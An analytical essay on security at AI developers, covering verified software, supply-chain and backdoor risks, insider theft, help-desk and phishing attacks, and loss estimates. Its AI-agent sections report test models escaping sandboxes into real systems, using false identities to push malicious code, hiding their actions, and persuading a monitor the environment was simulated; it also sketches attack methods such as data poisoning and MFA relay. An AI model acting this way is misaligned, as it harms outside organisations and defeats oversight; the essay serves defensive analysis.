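Many people share models as pickle files, a Python format for saving data that can include instructions that run when somebody loads the file. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* reports that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models with malicious instructions on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Proving that the pickle loader is correct wouldn't help, because a correct loader runs the instructions. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* recommends safetensors, a safer format that holds the weights without any code. A safetensors loader would be a good candidate for a proof, since its specification could forbid running anything from the file or reading past its end.

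Model weights can be dangerous even when they are stored in a safe file format. An attacker can train a model to behave normally until it receives a trigger, such as a specific phrase. A hash confirms that a company downloaded the file that the publisher uploaded, but it doesn't reveal what the publisher trained the model to do. Nobody can write a specification that separates a backdoor from the other patterns a model has learned.

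Attackers can also plant a backdoor through the training data, much of which comes from public websites. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A company can record a hash of its dataset to detect later tampering, but this doesn't detect documents poisoned before the company collected them.

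An engineer who distrusts a program's build can repeat it and compare the results. With a trained model this doesn't work, because an honest repetition gives different weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the steps matters. In the 16-bit format that the GPUHammer team attacked, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048:

*(2048 + 1) − 2048 = 0, but (2048 − 2048) + 1 = 1*

During training, thousands of processors add up numbers in an order that can vary from run to run, which slightly changes the results. These differences grow over later steps, so the final hashes would differ even if nobody had tampered with anything.

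Engineers can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training. To repeat a training run, they would still need the same kind of hardware and software, and for the largest models a second run could cost tens of millions of dollars. Even a perfect repetition would not reveal poisoned data, because training on the same documents would produce the same backdoor. It could reveal only a change to the procedure, such as someone secretly adding unrecorded data.

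A check that needs less computation is to save the model at intervals during training, rerun a few of the segments between saves, and allow for small differences in the results. But if an attacker interfered with one segment out of a hundred, an auditor who reran one at random would have a 1% chance of picking it. Even then, the check would miss any change smaller than the allowed differences.

### What proofs do to supply-chain risk

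| Risk | Effect of verification |
|---|---|
| Accidental bugs in other people's libraries | Large reduction |
| Malicious code in a library's source or binary | Some reduction, if the proof covers the binary and forbids the harm |
| Interference between builds on a shared system | Potentially a large reduction, but nobody has verified such a system |
| Stolen publishing accounts and malicious installation scripts | Little direct effect |
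| Tampered weights and training data | Almost none |
| One failure that affects every company at once | Possibly an increase |

Proofs may also help indirectly by letting companies install updates later. After an earlier incident, OpenAI began introducing a setting that rejects very new packages, but the two infected devices didn't have it yet. A one-day wait would have avoided the TanStack and LiteLLM attacks, which were discovered within an hour, but not the XZ attack, which went unnoticed for weeks. Waiting normally has the serious drawback of delaying urgent security fixes, but a verified library should need fewer of them, so its users could safely wait longer.

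The XZ, TanStack and LiteLLM attacks all predate the proofs of October 2026, so they are part of the existing risk. Attackers who lose a software route are still more likely to move to supply chains than to hardware. They don't have to enter a building, one package can reach thousands of companies, and the TanStack attacker was able to reuse a published script from an attack in 2025. Ordinary criminals can carry out supply chain attacks, and some already do.

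### Relying on a few checkers and libraries

If proofs make one library clearly safer than its rivals, most companies will probably adopt it. Suppose ten libraries do the same job, each serves a tenth of all AI companies, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of a serious compromise. The chance that all ten are compromised in the same year is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If every company switches to a single verified library with a 1% chance of compromise, each company's risk falls from 5% to 1%, but the chance that all of them are compromised in the same year rises to 1%. A single company should welcome the change, but the decision is harder for a government that worries about several companies losing their model weights at once.

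Proof tools pose the same kind of risk to many libraries at once. Both the Lean runtime and IronFleet's build tool have had serious bugs. An attacker who tampered with a popular checker could get false proofs accepted for many programs, and few people would look for mistakes in code they believed a machine had checked. Independent checkers add protection for fairly little work, because a company can rerun its existing proofs instead of writing new ones. Keeping a second library ready takes more work, but encryption and model loading are probably important enough to justify it.

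## Insiders and AI agents with legitimate access

An insider can copy a model's weights without finding a flaw in the access-control software, because the company has already given that person access. The software correctly allows the request under its rules. A proof guarantees that the software follows those rules, but someone at the company has to choose them.

### A rule for reading the weights

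Suppose forty engineers work on a model whose weights fill one terabyte, and a verified program controls access to the file. The program's first rule is

*release the weights to u only if u is on the team*

The proof covers every possible request, so nobody outside the team can get the weights by exploiting the program, but a dishonest engineer on the team can request them. If each of the team's forty members has an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights (a made-up figure), the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Cutting the team to ten reduces this to about 10% and requires no new proof.

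The company then adds two-person approval:

*release the weights to u only if u is on the team and another member v, different from u, has approved the request*

The chance that the forty include two willing engineers is about 6%, and those two would still have to find each other. Bribery is also harder, because if one bribery attempt in five succeeds, as in the earlier example, two chosen engineers will both accept only one time in 25. But the rule depends on approvers checking what they approve. If an honest colleague has a one-in-five chance of approving a plausible request without checking it, a thief who asks three colleagues gets approval 49% of the time. The program also compares only accounts, so an engineer with a second account or a colleague's password can satisfy the rule alone.

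The third rule is the limit on outgoing data that Gekker and colleagues propose:

*no more than one gigabyte leaves the cluster on any day, whoever asks*

Engineers can still run the model inside the cluster. If the company has a 0.5% chance of noticing a thief on each of the 1,000 days that copying now takes, the thief's chance of staying undetected throughout is 0.995^1000, or 0.7%. The limit has to cover all engineers combined, because an allowance of one gigabyte a day per engineer would let someone controlling all forty accounts finish in 25 days. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the copying time to 250 days and raises the chance of staying undetected to 29%.

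None of these rules helps much if one administrator can add people to the team or raise the limit. The specification therefore also has to cover changes to the rules and require two people to approve them. Most companies will also want an emergency override for when a training run is failing and the second approver can't be reached, and a thief would probably try the override first.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

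Google hired the engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. It gave him access to confidential information about their hardware and software, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced his indictment in 2024. Prosecutors alleged that he got past Google's system for detecting leaks by pasting text from its files into a notes app on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. They also alleged that while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building.

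Ding copied more than 2,000 pages over about a year, starting in May 2022. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists secrets about Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but no model weights. A limit of one gigabyte a day would delay the theft of weights for years, but it would hardly have slowed Ding, because 2,000 pages would probably fit within a single day's allowance.

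On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a sentence of one year minus a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

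Gekker and colleagues cite Ding's original conviction when they argue that states seek American AI technology through insiders. The case supports that claim less strongly since the August ruling, and is now more useful as an example of how little skill an insider needs. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding kept it up for about a year.

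Courts have punished other insiders more heavily. The Justice Department announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a Californian company that developed missile-detection technology. Peter Williams, a former executive at the defence company L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). He had sold hacking tools to a Russian broker. Verification would help a little against an insider like Williams, because hacking tools exploit flaws and verified software has fewer of them.

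### Bribed support staff and workers with false identities

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that criminals had paid several support workers outside the United States to collect customers' details. The workers used systems they needed for their jobs. The criminals wanted the details to help them deceive customers, and they demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, dismissed the workers and estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. The theft affected about 69,000 customers, but the criminals got no passwords or private keys because the support workers had no access to them.

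A tighter rule could let a support worker open a customer's record only while that customer has a pending request. This would stop workers from browsing, but somebody who helps 40 customers a day would still see about 10,000 records a year. Over a year, seven bribed workers could collect as many records as the Coinbase thieves did.

Other insiders are dishonest from the day they are hired. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs using stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Some rely on "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the employers' laptops running so the workers appear to be in the country. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to 102 months in prison for running one. The Justice Department said the scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American companies and brought in more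 than $17 million. Most of that money was wages, but the workers had the same access as someone who takes a job in order to steal.

All these crimes predate the proofs of October 2026, so none of them is displaced risk. Blocked hackers might add to the total by turning to bribery, which the Coinbase case suggests ordinary criminals can manage when the staff are poorly paid and the data is easy to sell. An AI company's support workers might be just as easy to bribe for users' data, but they shouldn't be able to read model weights, and the engineers who can are few and usually very well paid. I therefore expect criminals of this kind to shift more towards users' data than towards weights.

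### Leaks of model weights

The best-known leaks of model weights involved copies that the developer had given out. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the weights of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked them in a compressed form, like the 4-bit copy described above. Verified access control on the developer's servers would not have prevented either leak, because the weights were already on other people's machines.

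In a more recent case, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day of its limited release, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. As far as anyone has reported, the group got to use the model but did not obtain its weights. This matters because a developer can cut off unauthorised users but can't take back copied weights.

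### AI agents as users

An AI agent needs accounts and permissions to do its work, much as an employee does. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, notes that the US government defines insider risk as harm done through authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly". Apollo argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency would pose the same risk, and that existing insider programmes have not adapted. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) adds that AI systems, like people, vary in trustworthiness and can be subverted by outsiders.

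In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models could reach only an internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI (2026) reports that they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder entered through flaws in dataset-processing software, then used stolen credentials to spread through several internal clusters. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems.

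OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that built the tests. Irregular specialises in testing AI models, so expertise alone evidently doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

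| Incident | How the agents reached the internet | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | Code flaw | More code flaws, then stolen credentials |
| Four incidents with Claude models | Misconfiguration | Mostly basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Granted permission | Unauthorised actions on the live internet |

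The last row comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which explains that the British testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Verification would have helped most in the Hugging Face case, since proofs could have ruled out the flaws in the package service and the dataset software. They might not have stopped the intruder from spreading. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) notes that Hugging Face later acknowledged mistakes in how it had assigned permissions, though Delinea sells software for managing permissions. For the Claude incidents, the useful proof would have shown that the network's actual settings left no path from the test machines to the internet. Amazon already offers its cloud customers tools that look for such unintended paths. In the British test, such a proof would have failed for a reason the testers already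 knew.

### Who decides what an agent may do

Formally verified permissions can restrict an AI agent more completely than they can restrict a person, who can memorise a design or photograph a screen. An agent can act only through the connections that software provides. A company could confine an agent to one partition of a machine, as the HACMS engineers did with their red team.

Telling an agent what to do is much less reliable. In one of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Nobody had written down which systems were off limits. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added hints that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 was harder to deter, and stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of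 its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Few companies would rely on instructions alone if an employee with access to anything valuable failed 30% of the time.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance, well above formal verification. Such a framework sets out what an agent may do, and a proof can ensure that the software allows nothing else. But companies often learn what to forbid only after something goes wrong. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a manager who does not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has paid its first four-figure one.

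Two-person approval is also harder to apply to agents, because they take so many actions so quickly. Delinea counts roughly 17,600 recovered actions in the Hugging Face intrusion, over about four and a half days. At one minute each, reviewing them would take one person 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Realistically, approval can be required only for rare and dangerous actions, such as reading weights or opening a new connection to the internet.

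A second AI system could review the rest, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. If a company uses two copies of one model as u and v, that is close to letting one engineer act as both through two accounts. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Another type, which blocks actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

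### Vetting staff

Ordinary background checks cover little more than criminal records and past jobs. The government-style checks that Gekker and colleagues want to adapt for AI companies also examine finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and mental health treatment, and can include fingerprints and a polygraph test. Fingerprinting applicants and meeting them in person would make it much harder to get hired under a stolen identity. Predicting who will become disloyal is harder. Google hired Ding in 2019 and he began copying files three years later, so a check at hiring would probably have found nothing. Repeated checks might have picked up his stay of nearly five months in China, but many honest employees also make long visits to their families.

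Even a fairly accurate check for insider threats would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose four of a company's 2,000 employees would steal its secrets, and the check catches half of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag two thieves and about 40 honest employees. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. PNNL's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a US national laboratory's report about nuclear sites, lists scarce data among the reasons insiders are difficult to detect.

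Such mistakes would heavily affect foreign staff, on whom American AI companies depend. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

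Just Security proposes screening employees according to their level of access. Most would need only basic screening, people who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would face questions about foreign ties, and the few who can move raw model weights would face the closest and most frequent checks. This seems sensible, and it gets cheaper as fewer people can move the weights.

California law complicates the plan because it gives people the right to see certain background reports that an outside firm prepares about them. Tom Lyons, who works on countering economic espionage, told the US Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since candidates shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive details and send companies only a recommendation. But the 40 honest employees in the example would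 then have no way to correct a mistake, so they would need another way to appeal.

Two-person approval and export limits avoid this problem because they apply to everyone, so the company doesn't have to guess who is disloyal. But they slow people down. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls and acknowledged that this slowed its research. The delay is probably worth accepting for the handful of actions that could release a complete set of weights. Applying the same rules to every document would have made Ding's theft harder, but it would also have hindered thousands of engineers who needed those documents for their work.

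## Stolen credentials and deceived staff

An outsider who takes over an employee's account has the same access as the employee. The rule "release the weights to u only if u is on the team" doesn't prevent this, because the software treats anyone who logs in to u's account as u. The easiest person to deceive may be a help desk worker, whose job is to get people back into their accounts.

### A call to the help desk

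Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, paid the IT company Cognizant to run its help desk. Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 a hacker phoned several times, asked for new passwords and got them. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes a transcript from Clorox's lawsuit in which the caller says "I don't have a password, so I can't connect" and the agent offers to provide one. An attack of this kind needs no software flaw:

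1. The caller claims to be an employee who has lost a password.
2. The agent resets it. The reset tool checks that the agent has permission to reset passwords, which is true.
3. The caller logs in. The login service issues a session token, a secret value that the browser sends with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again.
4. Internal systems check the token and release whatever the employee may see.

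The attack could have succeeded even if someone had verified all these programs and every theorem held. The software could have refused at step 2 only if its specification required more than the agent's authorisation.

Clorox had a stricter rule, but it relied on people to follow it. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Cognizant's agents were supposed to send callers to a self-service tool. If the tool was unavailable, they had to ask for the manager's name and the caller's user name, then email both the employee and the manager. Clorox says the agents skipped these checks. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of services and that it performed them reasonably.

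A reset tool could have enforced the procedure by refusing to continue until the agent typed in the right answers. But a manager's name is often easy to find online, so a proof that the tool always asks for it would mainly keep out callers who hadn't prepared. A better specification would be

*change u's login only if a device already registered to u signs the request, or u's manager approves it from a registered device*

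The attacker could still try to deceive the manager. An employee who lost every device while the manager was away would have to come to the office with identification, which is inconvenient but probably acceptable for people with access to model weights.

### What two intrusions cost

Clorox is seeking $380 million from Cognizant, according to SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack*. Of that, $49 million is for repairing the damage, and most of the rest is for interrupted business. The figures are Clorox's own, as plaintiff, and Cognizant disputes its responsibility. The intrusion was discovered in the same month, so it went unnoticed for three weeks at most.

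Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer, told MPs that attackers got in on 17 April 2025 by impersonating someone whose details they had (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The deception also involved an outside company. A commentary from King's College London suggests that a contractor's support desk reset an administrator's password, but M&S's own evidence doesn't confirm this.

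M&S noticed the intruders after two days, on 19 April, but still expected to lose about £300 million in profit before insurance, partly because it shut down many of its own systems to contain the attack. Its online shop lost roughly £10 million in profit each week it stayed closed. Norman also said that old and new systems were so interconnected that they were hard to separate. Verified isolation might have helped by limiting an intruder with one login to the systems that account needed.

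Two days would be far too long if the intruder wanted model weights. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes. Gekker and colleagues propose a limit of one gigabyte a day, which would leave the same intruder with 0.2% of the file after two days.

### Cases at AI developers

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Executives told the staff that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024. Fortune (2024) adds that the hacker was not thought to have ties to a foreign government. Nobody has publicly explained how the hacker got in, so the case can't be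 classed as either a stolen login or a software flaw. It does show that workplace chat can hold a lot of valuable information even when a company keeps its models on separate systems.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* reports a smaller case of this method from November 2025. Attackers used deceptive text messages to get into Mixpanel, a company that analysed visits to OpenAI's website for developers, and exported information that identified some of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI says that its own systems were not breached and that the attackers got no passwords, keys or chats.

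In April 2026, a group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without authorisation by combining a contractor's access with a guess about the model's location. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from the training-data company Mercor. Anthropic saw no sign that the activity went beyond its vendor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Since the contractor belonged to the group, this was closer to insider misuse than to theft of a login.

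### How a hardware key recognises the real site

Many companies ask for a code from the employee's phone as well as a password. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an extortion group gets past both. The group hires people to phone employees, often on their personal mobiles, and pose as the IT department. The caller sends the employee to a copy of the company's login page. As the employee types, the group enters the same password and code on the real page, then adds its own device to the account so it can get back in. In one case it then downloaded more than a million files.

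The group targeted dozens of organisations without using a flaw in any product. Heaton's *The call that comes from your own IT desk* (2026) reports that Google traced about $10.7 million in Bitcoin payments to the group between January and May 2026. By the summer it was calling staff at some of the largest American private equity firms and hedge funds, according to Goodwin's *Hackers Are Calling* (2026).

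The trick works because a six-digit code is valid wherever the employee types it. A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, produces an answer that is valid on only one site. When an employee registers the key with a site, the key creates a private number, which it never reveals, and a matching public number, which the site stores. A login then goes as follows:

1. The site sends a new random number, c.
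2. The browser adds a, the address of the page that is actually open.
3. The key looks for a private number registered for that address. If it has one, it uses it to sign c and a together.
4. The site checks the signature with the public number. It also checks that c is the number it just sent and that a is its own address.

When an employee opens a fake login page, the browser gives the security key the fake address, and the key has nothing registered for it. If attackers intercepted a signed response and changed the address in it, the signature would no longer match. This protection works even if the employee doesn't notice anything wrong. Passkeys work the same way but can be stored on a phone or laptop.

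The login check is a good target for formal verification because its rule is precise. A proof could establish that the login server never opens a session without a valid signature for its own address. The proof would assume that the browser reports the address correctly and that nobody can forge signatures.

Security keys have done very well in practice. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it made keys compulsory in early 2017. Google had no control group, however, and could count only the takeovers it knew about. In a 2019 study by Google and two American universities, text-message codes stopped 76% of targeted attacks and phone prompts stopped 90%, while no user who relied only on security keys fell victim. Events in 2022 came close to a natural experiment, when apparently the same attackers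 sent deceptive texts to staff at Twilio and Cloudflare. Employees at both companies typed their passwords into fake pages. The attackers got into Twilio's systems but not Cloudflare's, where every login needed a hardware key.

### Getting around the key

Attackers have since targeted the steps before and after the signature. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) analyses a campaign that began in April 2026, in which callers tell Microsoft 365 users they need to register a passkey. The victim logs in on a fake page, and the attackers use the login details on the real one. The fake site then gives the victim pointless tasks, such as saving a list of words as a "recovery key", apparently to keep them busy while the attackers register their own passkey. Microsoft's genuine email about the new passkey would look like confirmation that the victim's registration had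 worked. Bordjiba inferred this last part from the fake site's code and did not observe a takeover.

Attackers also steal session tokens, because a key protects only the login. BlackFile reused stolen tokens to read files, and Paganini (2026) reports in *IT Help Desk Impersonation Lets Hackers Bypass MFA* that other attackers posed as IT staff to steal Microsoft 365 sessions. An attacker can also bypass the key if the help desk will replace a lost one for any convincing caller.

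| Attack | Rule the software would need |
|---|---|
| Passing on a password and code | Open a session only for a signature tied to the real address |
| Registering the attacker's passkey | Add a login method only from a company device and with an existing key |
| Reusing a stolen session token | Accept a token only from the device that first received it |
| Help-desk reset | Change a login only with approval from a registered device |

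Companies can already buy some of these rules. Bordjiba recommends policies that restrict new login methods according to the network, the device and the methods already on the account.

Attackers seem mostly to have looked for accounts without the new defence, much as British thieves looked for cars without steering locks. Both BlackFile and the passkey campaign collected codes and phone approvals, so they needed accounts that still accepted them. The evidence doesn't clearly show tactical displacement, in which attackers invent new tricks because keys block an old one. Help-desk deception, for example, was used in the Clorox attack almost three years before the passkey campaign.

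Measuring displacement would require counts of help-desk attacks before and after keys became compulsory, and a control group. No such figures seem to exist. Suppose attackers fool one employee in five with a fake page and one help-desk agent in ten with a phone call. If keys stopped every fake-page attack and all the attackers switched to phone calls, they would succeed half as often, so displacement (d) would be 0.5. Stricter reset rules would lower it.

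Some criminals may even turn up in person. TechNadu's *UNC3753 Targeted US Law Firms in Vishing Extortion Campaign* describes a second group that extorts money after deceiving staff by phone. People who may be connected to it posed as IT technicians and tried to enter offices to copy data onto USB drives. A law firm is much easier to enter than a data centre, but these attempts suggest that criminals are less reluctant to try physical access than one might assume.

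### Experiments with AI-written messages and voices

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers in four groups. An AI tool searched for public information about its targets and wrote them personalized messages.

| Emails | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing emails | 12% |
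| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI without help | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so each of the higher figures has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The personal emails clearly worked better than the generic ones, but the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between AI and the experts. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites stronger evidence from a study of 9,000 people at a university, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as those by communications professionals.

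Newer experiments mostly measure what people think of a message. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group read real phishing emails and another read AI-written ones based on public social-media data. The second group rated its emails as more realistic, with an average of 4.17 compared with 3.77. Among the 35 AI-written emails, the more personal ones aroused less suspicion. But people who know they are judging emails may behave differently from busy employees, and the ratings don't measure whether anyone would give away a password.

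A help desk also shouldn't rely on its agents to recognize AI-generated voices by ear. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners who tried to tell AI-generated scam calls from human recordings were right 37.5% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They often mistook real people for machines, so the result doesn't mean that the AI voices sounded more human than people do. Google Cloud reports that attackers already clone executives' voices from public recordings and use them in help-desk calls. A manager who approves resets by phone could be fooled in the same way.

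AI agents have also attempted deception without a person directing each step. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) describes the British test of Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet, for which the testers had removed the model's usual safeguards. The model researched the developers of an open-source project and used false identities to try to get them to approve malicious code, a method similar to the XZ attack. When people noticed, it tried to hide what it had done and continued under a new identity.

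### Has deception become the cheaper route?

AI has made deception easier, especially the research and writing behind personalized messages. It has been slower to replace human callers, whom BlackFile was still hiring in 2026. Larsen and colleagues think people also wrote some of BlackFile's follow-up emails, because the emails contained mistakes.

Finding software flaws has become cheaper too, as Claude's work on the 123 libraries showed. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that a startup called Cathedral says its agents broke into business software used by Anthropic. No study seems to compare the two costs directly, but searching for flaws used to take a lot of expert labour, which is the part AI replaces best.

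Suppose a deception campaign used to cost 100, including 30 for research and writing, and a software attack cost 1,000, including 900 for finding the flaw. If AI makes the research and writing free and the search for flaws ten times cheaper, the campaign now costs 70 and the software attack 190. Deception is still cheaper, but the software attack now costs less than three times as much, down from ten times. These figures are invented, but AI has probably lowered both costs in reality too and narrowed the gap between them. AI callers that could hold thousands of convincing conversations at once might widen it again.

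An attacker can spend their whole budget searching verified code without finding anything that breaks the proven property, so the money is better spent on phoning staff to deceive them. When an AI company verifies its software, it therefore has good reason to stop accepting passwords and one-time codes as well, and to make account resets strict for the few people who can access the model weights.

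## How much risk remains for each kind of attacker

An AI company that verifies its software and tightens its account resets will want an estimate of how much safer it is. A simple formula gives one. Set the expected loss before verification at 1, and let

- s be the share of that loss that comes through software flaws,
- e be the share of the software loss that proofs remove,
- d be the share of blocked attacks that succeed another way, and
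- h be the harm such an attack does, relative to the one it replaces.

Proofs remove s·e of the loss, and a fraction d·h of that comes back by another route:

*remaining loss = 1 − s·e·(1 − d·h)*

With the illustrative values s = 0.3, e = 0.8, d = 0.25 and h = 1, the remaining loss is 1 − 0.24 × 0.75 = 0.82. The table splits this loss into its parts and shows the results for other values of d and h.

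| | Before | d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.9, h = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss through software flaws | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Loss through other routes all along | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Loss that moved | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Share through other routes | 70% | 92% | 93% | 94% | 94% |

If a quarter of blocked attacks succeed another way (d = 0.25), the other routes' share of the loss rises from 70% to about 93%, although only 6% of the original loss moves to them. Nearly all of that rise is concentration, which happens because the proofs prevent losses through the verified software, rather than displacement to other routes. The proofs save 18% of the original loss in this case. If nine in ten blocked attacks succeed another way, the other routes' share is only about one point higher, but the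 proofs save just 2.4%.

As before, proofs make matters worse only if d·h is above 1. At d = 0.25, a displaced attack would have to do more than four times the harm of the original, which seems unlikely. At d = 0.9, it would have to do only 11% more. An engineer recruited by a foreign state could easily exceed that by both copying the current model's weights and explaining how to train the next model.

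### Estimating s from breach reports

Two annual reports give almost the same figure for the share of breaches that begin with a software flaw. The American telecoms company Verizon (2026) reports 31%, from a sample of more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Mandiant, 2026) reports 32%, based on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025.

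| How the intruders got in | Share of Mandiant's investigations |
|---|---|
| Software flaw | 32% |
| Voice phishing | 11% |
| Access that another group had already gained | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% |
| Malicious or compromised websites | 8% |
| Email phishing | 6% |
| Insiders, mostly North Korean IT workers | 6% |
| Another organisation's compromised accounts or systems | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

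These figures are why s is set at 0.3, but they are unstable. Verizon's figure was 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. With s at 0.2, the remaining loss would be 0.88.

These figures are also counts of breaches, which differ enormously in cost. Suppose 31 of 100 breaches come through software flaws. If 99 of the breaches cost $1 million each and one, which began with a phone call, costs $200 million, software flaws account for 31% of the breaches but only about 10% of the loss. If the most expensive breach came through a software flaw instead, software's share of the loss would be larger than its share of the breaches.

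The reports classify breaches by how the intruder first got in. An intruder may get in with a stolen password and then exploit a software flaw to reach the valuable files. That breach is counted under credentials, although formally verifying the software could have stopped it. In 10% of Mandiant's cases, intruders used access that another group had already gained, and that earlier group may well have exploited a flaw to get it.

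The percentages exclude break-ins whose origin investigators can't determine. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of how such intruders got in may be gone before anyone investigates. These intruders were spies, so the percentages are probably least reliable for the attackers AI developers fear most.

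AI developers also differ from the average victim in what they own and how they work. They keep much of what they own in the cloud, where attackers most often got in through voice phishing, at 23% of compromises, according to Google Cloud (2026). Their strong security teams should reduce losses from old, unpatched flaws, but they also run a lot of new, complicated software that few outsiders have examined. A value of s from 0.1 to 0.5 seems defensible, which would put the remaining loss between 0.94 and 0.70.

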